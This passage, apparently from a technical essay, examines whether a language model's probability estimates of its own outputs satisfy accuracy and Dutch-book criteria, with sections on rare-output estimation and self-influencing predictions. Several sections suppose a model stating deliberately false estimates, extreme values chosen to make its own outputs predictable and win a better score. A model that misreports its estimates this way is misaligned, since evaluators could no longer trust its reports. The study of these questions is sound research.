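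The two criteria also agree when testing is incomplete. Checking every logical connection among many events can take too much computation, so a tester might check only pairs and triples. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that the estimates that pass such a limited test form a closed convex set that is larger than the set of coherent estimates and contains all the possible cases. Moving estimates that fail the test to the nearest point of this set still improves the Brier score in every case, even if the result isn't fully coherent.

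Estimates that pass the accuracy criterion but fail the betting criterion are at distance exactly 0 from the closed convex hull, and the largest minimum profit a bettor can secure against them is also 0. Measuring either quantity therefore doesn't distinguish them from estimates that pass both criteria, and any test that tolerates rounding error would also accept them.

The forecaster can also remove the problem by moving the estimates an arbitrarily small amount into the interior of the convex hull, where no Dutch book exists. For the token that softmax can't rule out, an estimate of 10⁻¹² instead of 0 is enough.

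## Why are betting guarantees hard to obtain for a model's own outputs?

A Dutch book guarantees a profit only if both sides carry out the bets. Someone has to determine the results, the model has to keep one price for each event, the bettor has to find the right set of bets, and the loss has to matter to whoever bears it. A bettor can't count on any of this when the bets concern a model's own outputs. The accuracy criterion involves no bets, so it avoids some of these difficulties, but others still arise in a different form.

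### Settling the bets

A bet on the next output is easy to settle. The two sides agree on the prompt, the sampling settings and the parser, run the prompt once, and pay. (This assumes that stating the estimate doesn't change the output.)

However, all the bets in a Dutch book must concern the same draw. In the earlier example, a bettor sells bets on "yes" and "no" for 0.70 and 0.50 and pays out exactly 1, because a single output decides both. If a separate draw settles each bet, the bettor may have to pay twice. With true chances of 0.6 and 0.4, that happens 24% of the time, and the bettor loses 0.80. The bettor still makes 0.20 on average, but that profit is no longer guaranteed.

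A bet on the chance itself is harder to settle, since no single output reveals the chance. If the answer is one token long, anyone with the token probabilities can read the chance from them. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on protecting exercises against AI cheating, adds up the probabilities of all tokens that count as the same answer, such as versions with and without a leading space. This isn't possible for longer outputs if too many texts count as the event.

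The alternative is to estimate the chance by sampling. With n independent draws, the observed frequency differs from the chance by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²) (Hoeffding's inequality). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²), which is about 18,400 draws for an error of 0.01.

| What the two sides want to establish with 95% confidence | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| The chance to within 0.05 | 740 |
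| The chance to within 0.01 | 18,400 |
| The chance to within 0.001 | 1.8 million |
| That the chance is below 0.001, if the output never occurs | 3,000 |
| That the chance is below one in a million, if the output never occurs | 3 million |

The first three figures hold whatever the chance is, so they are conservative. For an error of 0.01, the usual normal approximation gives about 9,600 draws if the chance is 0.5 and fewer than 400 if the chance is 0.01. But the two sides can't plan on the smaller number unless they already know roughly what the chance is.

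*Fighting Fire with Fire* also states that the inequality requires the calls to be independent and the service to stay the same between them. A customer can't check either condition directly. If a company switches halfway through from a version that refuses a request with chance 3/4 to one that refuses with chance 1/4, the customer will see refusals about half the time, which is wrong for both versions.

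The accuracy criterion is meaningful even if no bets are settled. The estimates 0.7 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" are dominated before anyone runs the prompt. This is only a partial advantage, because a bettor can also calculate the guaranteed profit in advance. Measuring how far the estimates are from the chances also requires the same samples as settling a bet.

Comparing two estimates can take fewer draws, because the difference between their expected Brier scores equals the difference between their squared distances from the output's actual chance. If that chance is 0.6, an estimate of 0.6 scores better than an estimate of 0.5 by an average of 0.01 per draw. After about 400 draws, that difference is twice its standard error.

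### When the output is rare

If an output doesn't occur in n draws, the two sides can rule out chances above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out chances above one in a million therefore takes about three million draws, the number in the table. But even if the true chance is one in ten million, there is a 26% probability that the output appears at least once in three million draws, and then they can't conclude that its chance is below one in a million. For chances far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out.

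In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking timing information. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand responses each from the original and the retrained model typically contained no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell from these samples whether the training had helped. Finding out by plain sampling took a few hundred thousand responses.

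Several groups have found ways to use fewer samples. Most rely on importance sampling, which draws from an altered model that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the alteration by counting each occurrence as p/q, where p is the probability of that response under the original model and q is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001, and the altered model makes each harmful response 1,000 times as likely. Then 500 draws from the altered model contain about 50 harmful responses, each counting as 1/1,000, so the estimate is about 0.05/500, or 0.0001. If the 500 draws came from the original model, the probability of seeing no harmful responses would be 95%.

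In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) added a vector to models' internal activations to push them towards harmful answers. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted the model's weights, and tested events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events that involved particular tokens and had probabilities below 10⁻⁷, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

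These estimates are still too rough for settling many bets. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly ran their estimates on the early model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, but a bet that pays in proportion to the estimated chance could pay 16 times too much.

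The losing side could also dispute the method. If the altered model rarely produces one kind of harmful response, the sample will probably contain no examples of it. The estimate will then be too low, but the corrections for the other responses will look normal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed corrections can't show that nothing is missing.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. A program pauses partway through a batch of responses, groups the unfinished ones by how promising they look, and copies those in sparse groups while dropping some from crowded ones. The copies share the group's total weight, so the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups. For a toxic continuation of a children's story, which had a chance of about 1.2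 in 100,000, the best versions were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

But the samples remain usable if the two sides later disagree about what counts as toxic. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused their old samples, their estimates were off by at most 14%. Two methods that steer sampling towards the original event, including the one from Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low.

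Reichherzer and colleagues take the difference between a model before and after safety training and apply it in reverse, increasing it until failures become common. They then extrapolate back to estimate how often the real model fails. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method requires the full token probabilities of both versions, which outsiders can get only for open models.

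The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate the probabilities of a network's outputs without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with a mathematical description of a network's inputs and approximates how each layer transforms it. For probabilities of about two in a million, the method's relative error was below 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples took a similar amount of computation but could only detect probabilities a hundred times larger. However, the networks had random weights and random inputs. Extending the method to trained networks is an open problem, so researchers can't yet use it to settle a bet on a language model.

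Rare outputs are also a problem for the accuracy criterion, even when the chance is known. Squared distance gives nearly all small estimates excellent scores, and it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. If the chance is one in a million, an estimate ten times too high has a hundred times the squared error of one ten times too low.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of proper scores with an adjustable balance between the two kinds of mistake. For a true chance q and an estimate p, the penalty is

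∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

Setting α = 0 gives half the squared error. At α = 1.5, the penalties for tenfold overestimates and underestimates are almost the same, and at larger values the penalty is greater for underestimates. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is 0. Parulekar and Liu used these scores on a related problem, estimating how often random inputs lead a small model to favour a given token. Two of the leading methods swapped rank depending on α, so evaluators have another reason to choose a score in advance.

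### Two prices for one event

The simplest Dutch book is buying and selling the same bet at different prices. If a model gives an output a probability of 0.5 in one session and 0.7 in another, a bettor can buy at the first price, sell at the second and keep 0.2 whatever happens. This works only if someone makes the model trade at both prices.

Dragonevskiy measured such gaps by asking small models about the same claims in Russian, with yes or no answers, and in English, with true or false answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the average guaranteed profit was 0.15 per unit staked, from a gap of 0.30 between the two prices. The profit was 0.021 for the 3-billion version and 0.064 for the 7-billion version, even though the 7-billion version was almost perfectly coherent on most questions within a single format. Its inconsistencies were mainly about which of two mountains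 was higher or which of two rivers was longer, and almost none were about capital cities.

Measurement errors cause some gaps of this kind. Dragonevskiy discarded a first run because the Cyrillic letter used to label one answer shared its first token with the Russian word for "true", which inverted the results.

Dragonevskiy also proves that a model can quote two prices even if it fits its training text perfectly. Suppose two authors write equal amounts of text. The first always asserts that a certain bridge opened in 1932, and the second always denies it. The first uses British spelling in 80% of texts and American spelling in the rest, while the second does the reverse. After a passage in British spelling, the probability that the first author is writing is

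(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A perfectly fitted model therefore gives the claim about the bridge a probability of 0.8 after British spelling and 0.2 after American spelling. If someone treats both as prices for the claim itself, a bettor can buy at 0.2, sell at 0.8 and keep 0.6 no matter when the bridge opened. Training on more text from the same authors doesn't remove the difference, because next-token prediction never compares the probabilities of one claim in two contexts.

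The model hasn't reasoned badly about its training text, where spelling is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's spelling isn't evidence about the bridge. The two prices should match only if the people deploying the model have declared the two wordings equivalent.

For estimates of output chances, it matters which text has changed. If the prompt itself changes from British to American spelling, 0.8 and 0.2 can both be correct chances that the model will assert the claim. They are prices for bets on two different events, so a bettor who buys at 0.2 and sells at 0.8 can lose 0.40. With real prompts, Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful response by orders of magnitude.

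If the prompt stays the same and only the request for an estimate changes, the chance of a given output stays the same, so two different estimates of it can't both be right. Rewording the request could justify a different estimate only if the new wording carried information relevant to that chance, such as the temperature or the model version.

An evaluator can detect this inconsistency with the accuracy criterion even if no one trades in both sessions. If 0.7 and 0.5 are estimates of the same chance, replacing both with 0.6 reduces the total squared error by 0.02, whatever the chance is. But the evaluator still has to decide that the two answers belong to one set of estimates, since each could be reasonable on its own.

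Averaging also doesn't guarantee better yes-or-no judgements. Dragonevskiy replaced a model's answers to differently worded factual questions with the nearest consistent ones, and the proportion on the right side of 0.5 fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. This can happen because the theorem covers only total squared error.

### Finding the book

Even with settled bets and fixed prices, the bettor has to find a set of bets that guarantees a profit. For a parser with twelve possible outcomes, the linear program finds one immediately. The search is harder when events overlap, such as whether a response contains code, is in French or includes a table, because thirty such features have more than a billion combinations.

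Checking a full set of estimates for coherence is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Suppose someone gives probability 1 to each of several hundred statements like "the response contains code, or is in French, or has no table". If every combination of the features is possible, these estimates are coherent exactly when some combination makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

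The accuracy criterion has the same problem. Projection leaves estimates unchanged exactly when they are coherent, so a fast way to find projections would also be a fast way to check coherence.

One response is to consider only bettors with limited abilities. Dragonevskiy limits them to books with at most k related claims. For any fixed k, the time to check all such books grows only as a power of the number of claims. For example, 100 claims have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, which a computer can check quickly.

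Estimates can pass such a test and still be incoherent. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 each to a response being entirely in English, entirely in French and entirely in German. Any two of these estimates add up to 1, so a bettor limited to pairs can't guarantee a profit. A bettor who can sell all three bets receives 1.50 and pays out at most 1, for a profit of at least 0.50, or 0.167 per unit staked. The earlier result about partial tests showed that the accuracy criterion allows the same compromise.

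### Knowing everything except the answer

Limited computing power causes a deeper problem, because the probability that a model produces a given output is a mathematical fact about the model. The weights, prompt and settings determine it, but someone who has all three may still be unable to calculate it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty and contrasts it with uncertainty about facts such as how an unseen coin landed. More thinking can resolve logical uncertainty but can't reveal how the coin landed.

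The classical Dutch book test does not allow for logical uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bettor can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the forecaster doesn't. If a forecaster with full access to a model estimates the chance of an output at 0.5, and a bettor has calculated that it is 0.3, the bettor can sell the forecaster a contract that pays the value of that chance. The bettor receives 0.50 and pays out 0.30, for a certain profit of 0.20.

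The accuracy criterion has the same problem. If "possible" means consistent with everything that follows from what the estimator knows, then only the true chances are possible, and any estimate that differs from them is dominated. The criterion is useful to someone who can't do the sum only if a chance assignment counts as possible until somebody has actually ruled it out. The person applying the criterion then has to decide how much calculation to expect, which the theorems don't specify.

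Logical induction is an attempt to replace the classical test with one that a limited reasoner can pass. Each day, the reasoner announces prices for mathematical claims, including claims about what a program will output, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. Traders respond to each day's prices with strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time on day n grows no faster than some power of n. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while the possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

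Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard and that its prices must converge. If the price of a claim kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a trader could buy near 0.4 and sell near 0.6 forever, making about 0.2 each time. In the limit, the prices obey the probability axioms. Along the way, a logical inductor learns any pattern that a trader could otherwise efficiently exploit forever. For example, if no efficient method can predict a distant digit of π better than chance, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7.

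These guarantees don't protect the reasoner on any particular day. A trader who makes a million dollars and then stops hasn't exploited the reasoner in this sense, because the gains are finite. Coherence in the limit would even allow a reasoner to be certain of two contradictory claims about a program until it ran the program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices come to respect such relationships between claims earlier, but these results also hold only over the long run. They describe the known bounds on the speed of convergence as poor and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

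*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes another standard that limited agents can meet, this one for decisions. It requires an agent to test every hypothesis in some class infinitely often and to follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. Like logical induction, it sets a condition on an endless learning process. A language model with fixed weights doesn't revise its prices from day to day, so neither standard guarantees anything about the estimates it gives now. Logical induction does show that a sensible form of the betting test exists for reasoners who can't calculate everything.

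### Losing with nothing to lose

A person who loses money every day has a reason to change their betting prices. A language model owns nothing, and losing a bet doesn't change its weights, so a guaranteed loss measures how inconsistent its estimates are but doesn't deter it from giving them again.

A company could agree to pay the model's losses, but it would have a reason to protect itself instead of improving the estimates. It could refuse large bets, or buy slightly below each estimate and sell slightly above. For the estimates 0.7 and 0.5, a margin of 0.1 is enough. The company would buy the two bets for 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, so the guaranteed profit would disappear even though the estimates would be just as inconsistent as before. In general, the smallest margin that removes every Dutch book equals the guaranteed profit per unit staked, because both equal the largest change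 that any estimate needs to reach the nearest coherent set.

The accuracy criterion applies even if the model owns nothing, because dominated estimates are further from the truth than they need to be, whoever bears the consequences. But a poor accuracy score, like a lost bet, has no effect on a model unless someone uses the score to train models or choose between them.

Dragonevskiy tried training with both kinds of penalty, again on factual claims rather than models' own outputs. Adding the guaranteed profit to the training loss of the smallest Qwen2.5 model made its answers more consistent, but in two of four runs its accuracy on questions requiring a chain of comparisons fell to chance. Models could avoid the penalty by answering 0.5 to everything, or by being confidently and consistently wrong. Adding a Brier penalty for claims with known answers made these failures less common, and eight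 of ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance.

Training with the Brier penalty alone did not reduce the average profit from asking in two formats. The profit was 0.137 per unit staked, compared with 0.116 for models trained with neither penalty and 0.041 for models trained with both.

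## What happens when stating an estimate changes the output?

The results so far assume that an estimate has no effect on what it estimates. A language model can break this assumption, because it computes each token from all the preceding text, including any estimate it has written. A false estimate can then get a better score than an accurate one, and in some cases no estimate is accurate.

Suppose a user wants to know how likely a model is to recommend a certain product. If the user asks for the estimate in one session and the recommendation in another, the estimate doesn't affect the chance of the recommendation. But if the user asks for both in one conversation, with the estimate first, the number becomes part of the text that the model continues. A model that has just written "90%" may recommend the product more or less often than one that has just written "10%".

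An output chance is defined for a fixed prompt. Any number the model writes becomes part of the prompt for what follows, so a single conversation involves many output chances, one for each number it might write. An estimate is accurate if it equals the output chance after the model has written it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecaster has made the prediction.

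Most work on scoring excludes cases where stating an estimate changes the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person who wants the forecast can influence the event.

### A false statement with a better score

Suppose that when an AI system states an estimate p for an output, the chance of that output becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The only accurate estimate is then 0.5, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.6p.

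| Stated estimate | Resulting chance | Squared distance from the chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The accurate estimate has the worst expected Brier score of any estimate. If p is the stated estimate and q is the resulting chance, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term measures how unpredictable the output is, which forecasters normally can't change but can here. Stating 0 or 1 misstates the chance by 0.2, but it makes the output easier to predict, which lowers the second term by more than the misstatement raises the first.

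Measuring an estimate's distance from the chance removes this incentive, since an estimate of 0.5 then has an error of 0. But evaluators usually see outputs, not chances. If a developer rewarded a model for low Brier scores in conversations like this, training would favour writing 0 or 1.

In an example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate that a confidence of y has an expected Brier score of y(1 − y). Every level of confidence matches the chance, but only 0 and 1 get the best possible score, which is 0.

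### When can an estimate confirm itself?

Let f(p) be the chance of the output after the model states p as its estimate. If f is continuous, at least one estimate is accurate once stated, meaning that f(p) = p. This is because f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so f(p) must equal p at some point from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for estimates of several outputs at once.

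If raising the stated estimate p always lowers the chance, or raises it by less than the increase in p, there is only one estimate that matches the chance it produces. In the example above, repeatedly replacing the estimate with the resulting chance approaches that value. Stating 0.9 leads to a chance of 0.74, stating 0.74 leads to 0.644, and after ten corrections the estimate is 0.502.

Repeatedly correcting an estimate to match the chance it produces doesn't always lead to a stable estimate. Greaves imagines that Alice's boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so that if Alice's confidence in being promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. The two match at 0.5, but if she starts at 0.9 and keeps adopting the resulting chance, she alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. If she instead moved halfway towards the resulting chance, she would reach 0.5 in one step.

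Language models write estimates as text, so f is defined only for the numbers they can write. If a model uses two decimal places, there may be no number that exactly equals the chance that results from stating it. But if raising the number by 0.01 never changes the chance by more than 0.03, some number is within 0.02 of its chance. The chance can't be below the number at 0 or above it at 1, so some number has a chance at or above it while the next number has a chance at or below it. The gaps between these two numbers and their chances add up to at most 0.04, so one of the gaps is at most 0.02.

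A model's chances may not change this gradually. At temperature zero, every chance is 0 or 1, so only an estimate of 0 or 1 can match the chance that results from stating it. If the model produces the output after writing 0 but not after writing 1, no estimate will match.

### An output that occurs only if its estimate is low

Suppose the model produces output A if and only if it has estimated the probability of A to be below 0.5. Every estimate for A is then wrong by at least 0.5.

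The philosopher Michael Caie used a case like this in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) to argue that accuracy can require someone to break the probability axioms. As Campbell-Moore explains in *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), Caie proposes that someone choosing estimates should consider only how accurate each set would be if they adopted it.

| Estimates for A and not-A | Does A occur? | Squared error |
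|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | No | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | No | 0.50 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | Yes | 0.72 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | Yes | 1.125 |
| (0, 1) | Yes | 2 |

No pair of estimates for A and not-A has a lower error than (0.5, 1), although these add up to 1.5 and so are incoherent. The estimate for A has to be at least 0.5 to prevent A, and once A can't occur, 1 is exactly right for not-A. The best coherent pair, (0.5, 0.5), has twice the error.

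This is consistent with the projection theorem. The nearest coherent pair to (0.5, 1) is (0.25, 0.75), and its error is 0.125 lower whether or not A occurs. But the theorem compares the two pairs given the same outcome. Here, switching from (0.5, 1) to (0.25, 0.75) also changes the outcome from not-A to A, so the error rises from 0.25 to 1.125.

The betting criterion gives no guidance in this case, because Campbell-Moore shows that every estimate for A allows a sure loss. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, a bettor who knows the rule sells the forecaster a bet on A and never pays out. If the estimate is lower, the bettor buys the bet from the forecaster for less than 0.50 and collects 1.

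### What the replies hold fixed

Greaves also took the effects of estimates into account when comparing them, and used the results to criticize the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. In her main example, Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten other children are in a summerhouse. Each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out, where x is Emily's confidence that the child in front of her exists.

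If Emily believes what she sees, x is 1 and each of the ten other children has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her expected squared error is 0 for the visible child and 0.25 for each of the others, a total of 2.5. If she is certain that the visible child does not exist, all ten come out. She can predict this perfectly, so her total error is 1, all of it from the visible child. Greaves thought it plainly irrational to take this "epistemic bribe" and concluded that the pursuit of accuracy can't explain what makes beliefs rational.

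A model scored on its total error over many outputs could have an incentive to state one false estimate, if having that estimate in the conversation made its other outputs predictable.

Caie and Greaves both hold fixed the rule that connects estimates to events, and let the events vary with the estimates. Konek and Levinstein reply that this is the right way to judge the act of adopting an estimate, but not the state of having it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. On their view, estimates are like the detective's record and should be judged by how well they match the world, not by whether they make the world match them.

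Konek and Levinstein therefore hold the chances fixed at the values that result from the person's actual estimates, and ask whether other estimates would be more accurate. By this test, Emily should believe that the child exists, Alice's confidence should be 0.5, and Bob may have any level of confidence. Taking the bribe would still produce more accurate beliefs overall, but so might building a particle accelerator, and failing to build one doesn't make anyone's beliefs irrational.

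If Alice gets a promotion exactly when her confidence that she will get it is below 0.5, the same test rejects every estimate. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and compare it to a choice between two buttons that detect which one a person prefers, where the other button always pays more.

Campbell-Moore also holds the person's current estimates fixed. Someone who knows they give A a probability of 1/3 also knows that A will occur. From that position, the most accurate pair is (1, 0), and the incoherent pair (0.5, 1) has no special advantage. But adopting (1, 0) prevents A, which makes (0, 1) look best, and adopting (0, 1) makes A occur. Campbell-Moore suggests that sets or ranges of probabilities might be stable where single numbers are not. One example is the set containing 0 and 1, since someone who adopts either number will then judge the other more accurate.

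Her case against Caie's proposal is that it gives strange advice when the rule for A changes slightly:

- If A also occurs at an estimate of exactly 0.5, the best pair is (0.5, 0). Someone with these estimates can work out that A is certain, but still gives it only 0.5.
- If A occurs only for estimates between −0.25 and 0.5, and negative estimates are allowed, the best estimate is −0.25.
- Under the original rule, if the forecaster has to estimate A under two equivalent descriptions, the best estimates are 0.5 for one and 0 for the other.

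The best estimates can also depend on which score is used. Suppose A occurs if its estimate is at most 0.5, or if its estimate is at most 0.6 and the estimate for not-A is at least 0.2. A then occurs whether the estimates for A and not-A are (0.6, 0.2) or (0.5, 0). The first pair has the lower squared error, 0.20 against 0.25. The second has the lower absolute error, 0.5 against 0.6, and the lower logarithmic penalty, 0.693 against 0.734. When estimates don't affect what happens, proper scores agree on which estimates are dominated.

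Campbell-Moore also considers changing the betting criterion to minimize the average guaranteed loss on bets of a fixed size. This leads to the same estimates as minimizing absolute error. The accuracy and betting criteria always agree about ordinary true-or-false events, but if accuracy means squared error, they can favor different estimates when stating an estimate changes the output.

In his later paper *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie is "less certain" than some of his critics that such results refute the pursuit of accuracy. He compares this pursuit to consequentialism in ethics and suggests that if a simple theory gives sensible answers in most cases, its surprising answers might be discoveries rather than counterexamples.

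Konek and Levinstein's comparison is more useful than Caie's for a model's estimates. A user who asks for the chance of an output wants a number close to that chance, and a model that changes its output to match its estimate hasn't become any better at estimating. The case of output A also doesn't require anyone to be incoherent. No estimate for A stated inside the conversation can be accurate, but once the model has written 0.5, a person watching can privately estimate 0 for A and 1 for not-A and be exactly right.

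### Probabilities for one's own acts

Philosophers have debated whether people can have probabilities for acts they are still deciding whether to perform. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should not include such probabilities. Isaac Levi held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, meaning that people cannot assign probabilities to their own options while choosing among them.

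Part of their case was that bets can't measure these probabilities. Suppose someone usually drives to work, and would need a profit of at least 0.50 to make walking worthwhile. They decline a bet that costs 0.90 and returns 1 if they walk, because the profit is only 0.10. If the bet costs 9 and returns 10, they accept it and walk, because the profit is 1. Both bets cost 0.90 per unit returned, but only the second gives them enough reason to walk. Their choice therefore doesn't show how likely they were to walk before anyone offered a bet.

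Another argument was that the probabilities a person assigns to their own options are of no use in choosing between them. A person deciding whether to walk or drive compares what would happen after each, and doesn't need to know how likely they are to choose either one.

In 2002, Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments and concluded that people can deliberate about an act while predicting whether they will do it. James Joyce, replying to Levi the same year, argued that the betting argument relies on a mistaken view of how to measure belief. He also thought that people's beliefs about their own decisions are self-fulfilling, which would explain why these beliefs seem paradoxical. Hájek defended self-prediction again in 2016. If a bet changes the act, the bet is a poor way to measure the act's probability, but that probability may still exist.

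This reply is especially convincing for a language model, because its weights and sampler settings determine the chance of an output whether or not anyone bets. The problem with betting returns if the bet can change the chance it is supposed to measure. For example, a company that had sold bets on its model's refusals could change the model to refuse less often. Developers could also train the model to win the bet, or the terms of the bet could appear in the prompt.

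### Scoring predictions that influence events

Researchers have looked for scoring rules that reward accurate predictions even when the predictions influence events. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome. In Chan's model, which also includes audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes this incentive.

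Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a prediction has two possible outcomes and limited influence on them, some scoring rules make the best prediction as close as desired to a fixed point. One way to do this is to pay the forecaster

e^(kp) × (1 + k(y − p)),

where p is the stated estimate, y is 1 if the output occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and k is a positive number. Without any influence, this is an ordinary strictly proper score. With influence, the expected payment is highest where

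p − f(p) = f′(p)/k,

provided this point lies between 0 and 1. The left side is the error in the estimate, and f′(p) is the rate at which the chance changes with the estimate, so a larger k means a smaller error.

In the example with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the best estimate to state is 0.5 + 1.5/k. For k = 30 it is 0.55, which makes the chance 0.53. For k = 100 it is 0.515, which makes the chance 0.509. The disadvantage is that with k = 100, the factor e^(kp) is about 10⁴³ times as large at p = 1 as at p = 0, so a few high estimates would largely determine an average.

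Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can give this guarantee for predictions with more than two outcomes. This is a serious limitation for language models, which can usually give many different answers.

An evaluator who can draw the output more than once has another option. After the model states p, the evaluator copies the conversation and independently draws two outputs from it. Let y₁ and y₂ record whether the event occurred in each. The product

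(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

has an average of (p − q)², where q is the chance after that statement. A single product can be negative, but the average is the squared distance from the chance, so the model does best by stating a fixed point if there is one. The method extends to any number of outputs by adding up the products. It avoids the impossibility result because an ordinary scoring rule uses only one outcome.

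Even this score doesn't determine which fixed point a model should choose. In a case like Bob's leap, where every estimate brings about the matching chance, all estimates have an expected score of 0. The model could therefore make the output certain or impossible, by stating an estimate of 1 or 0, without losing accuracy.

Another approach changes what counts as the best prediction. A prediction is "performatively stable" if no other would score better against the outcomes that the original prediction produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this standard leads to fixed points. In the example, 0.5 is stable, but 0 is not, because it leads to a chance of 0.2, and an estimate of 0.2 would score better against that chance. Konek and Levinstein recommend essentially the same comparison, which holds the chances fixed while the estimates vary.

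### Separate sessions and a fixed sampler

The ordinary criteria apply again if the estimate can't affect the process that produces the output. The simplest way to ensure this is to ask for the estimate in a separate session and leave the model, prompt and sampling settings unchanged. The possible chance assignments are then the same for every estimate, so the projection theorem and the Dutch book theorem both hold.

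An estimate stated in one session can still affect outputs in another if something carries it between them. A service might save notes from one conversation and add them to the next, or a company might lower the temperature after seeing an estimate it didn't like. Training on the estimates can also affect later outputs, because it changes the weights. Earlier estimates then describe the old model, so an evaluator has to compare them with the old model's outputs.

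Asking for the estimate after the output, in the same conversation, also prevents the estimate from influencing that output. But the output is then in the model's context, and the model may give it a high probability simply because it occurred.

Sometimes users need the estimate and the output in the same conversation, for example when a model has to warn them before starting a task how likely it is to make a certain mistake. An evaluator can still apply the ordinary criteria by treating each possible warning as part of a fixed prompt. In separate sessions, the model estimates the chance of the mistake after a warning of 10%, after one of 20%, and so on. None of these estimates affects the chance it describes. They also show which warnings, if any, the model expects to be accurate once given.

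## Does calibration satisfy either criterion?

Calibration does not guarantee either criterion. A model's estimates can be perfectly calibrated even if every set of them guarantees a profit to someone betting against the model and is further from the truth than some other set in every possible case. Estimates that satisfy both criteria can also be badly calibrated.

### Calibrated to what, and over which questions?

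Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies, so it applies to estimates over a population of cases, while accuracy dominance and Dutch-book coherence apply to a set of estimates for a single prompt.

For output chances, the population is a collection of prompts. A model's estimates are calibrated if, over all the prompts where it puts the chance of a refusal at 0.3, the actual chance of refusal averages 0.3, and likewise for every other number it states. For correctness, the population is a collection of answers, and calibration requires that 30% of the answers the model gives a 0.3 chance of being right are right.

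Whether a model is calibrated depends on which questions are used to measure it. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, consider a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. If it is right 40% of the time and always says 0.4, it is perfectly calibrated over all the questions, but its confidence is too low on the easy ones and too high on the hard ones. It can also be incoherent. If it gives three mutually exclusive answers to one question and says 0.4 for each, its probabilities add up to 1.2.

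### What calibration promises a bettor

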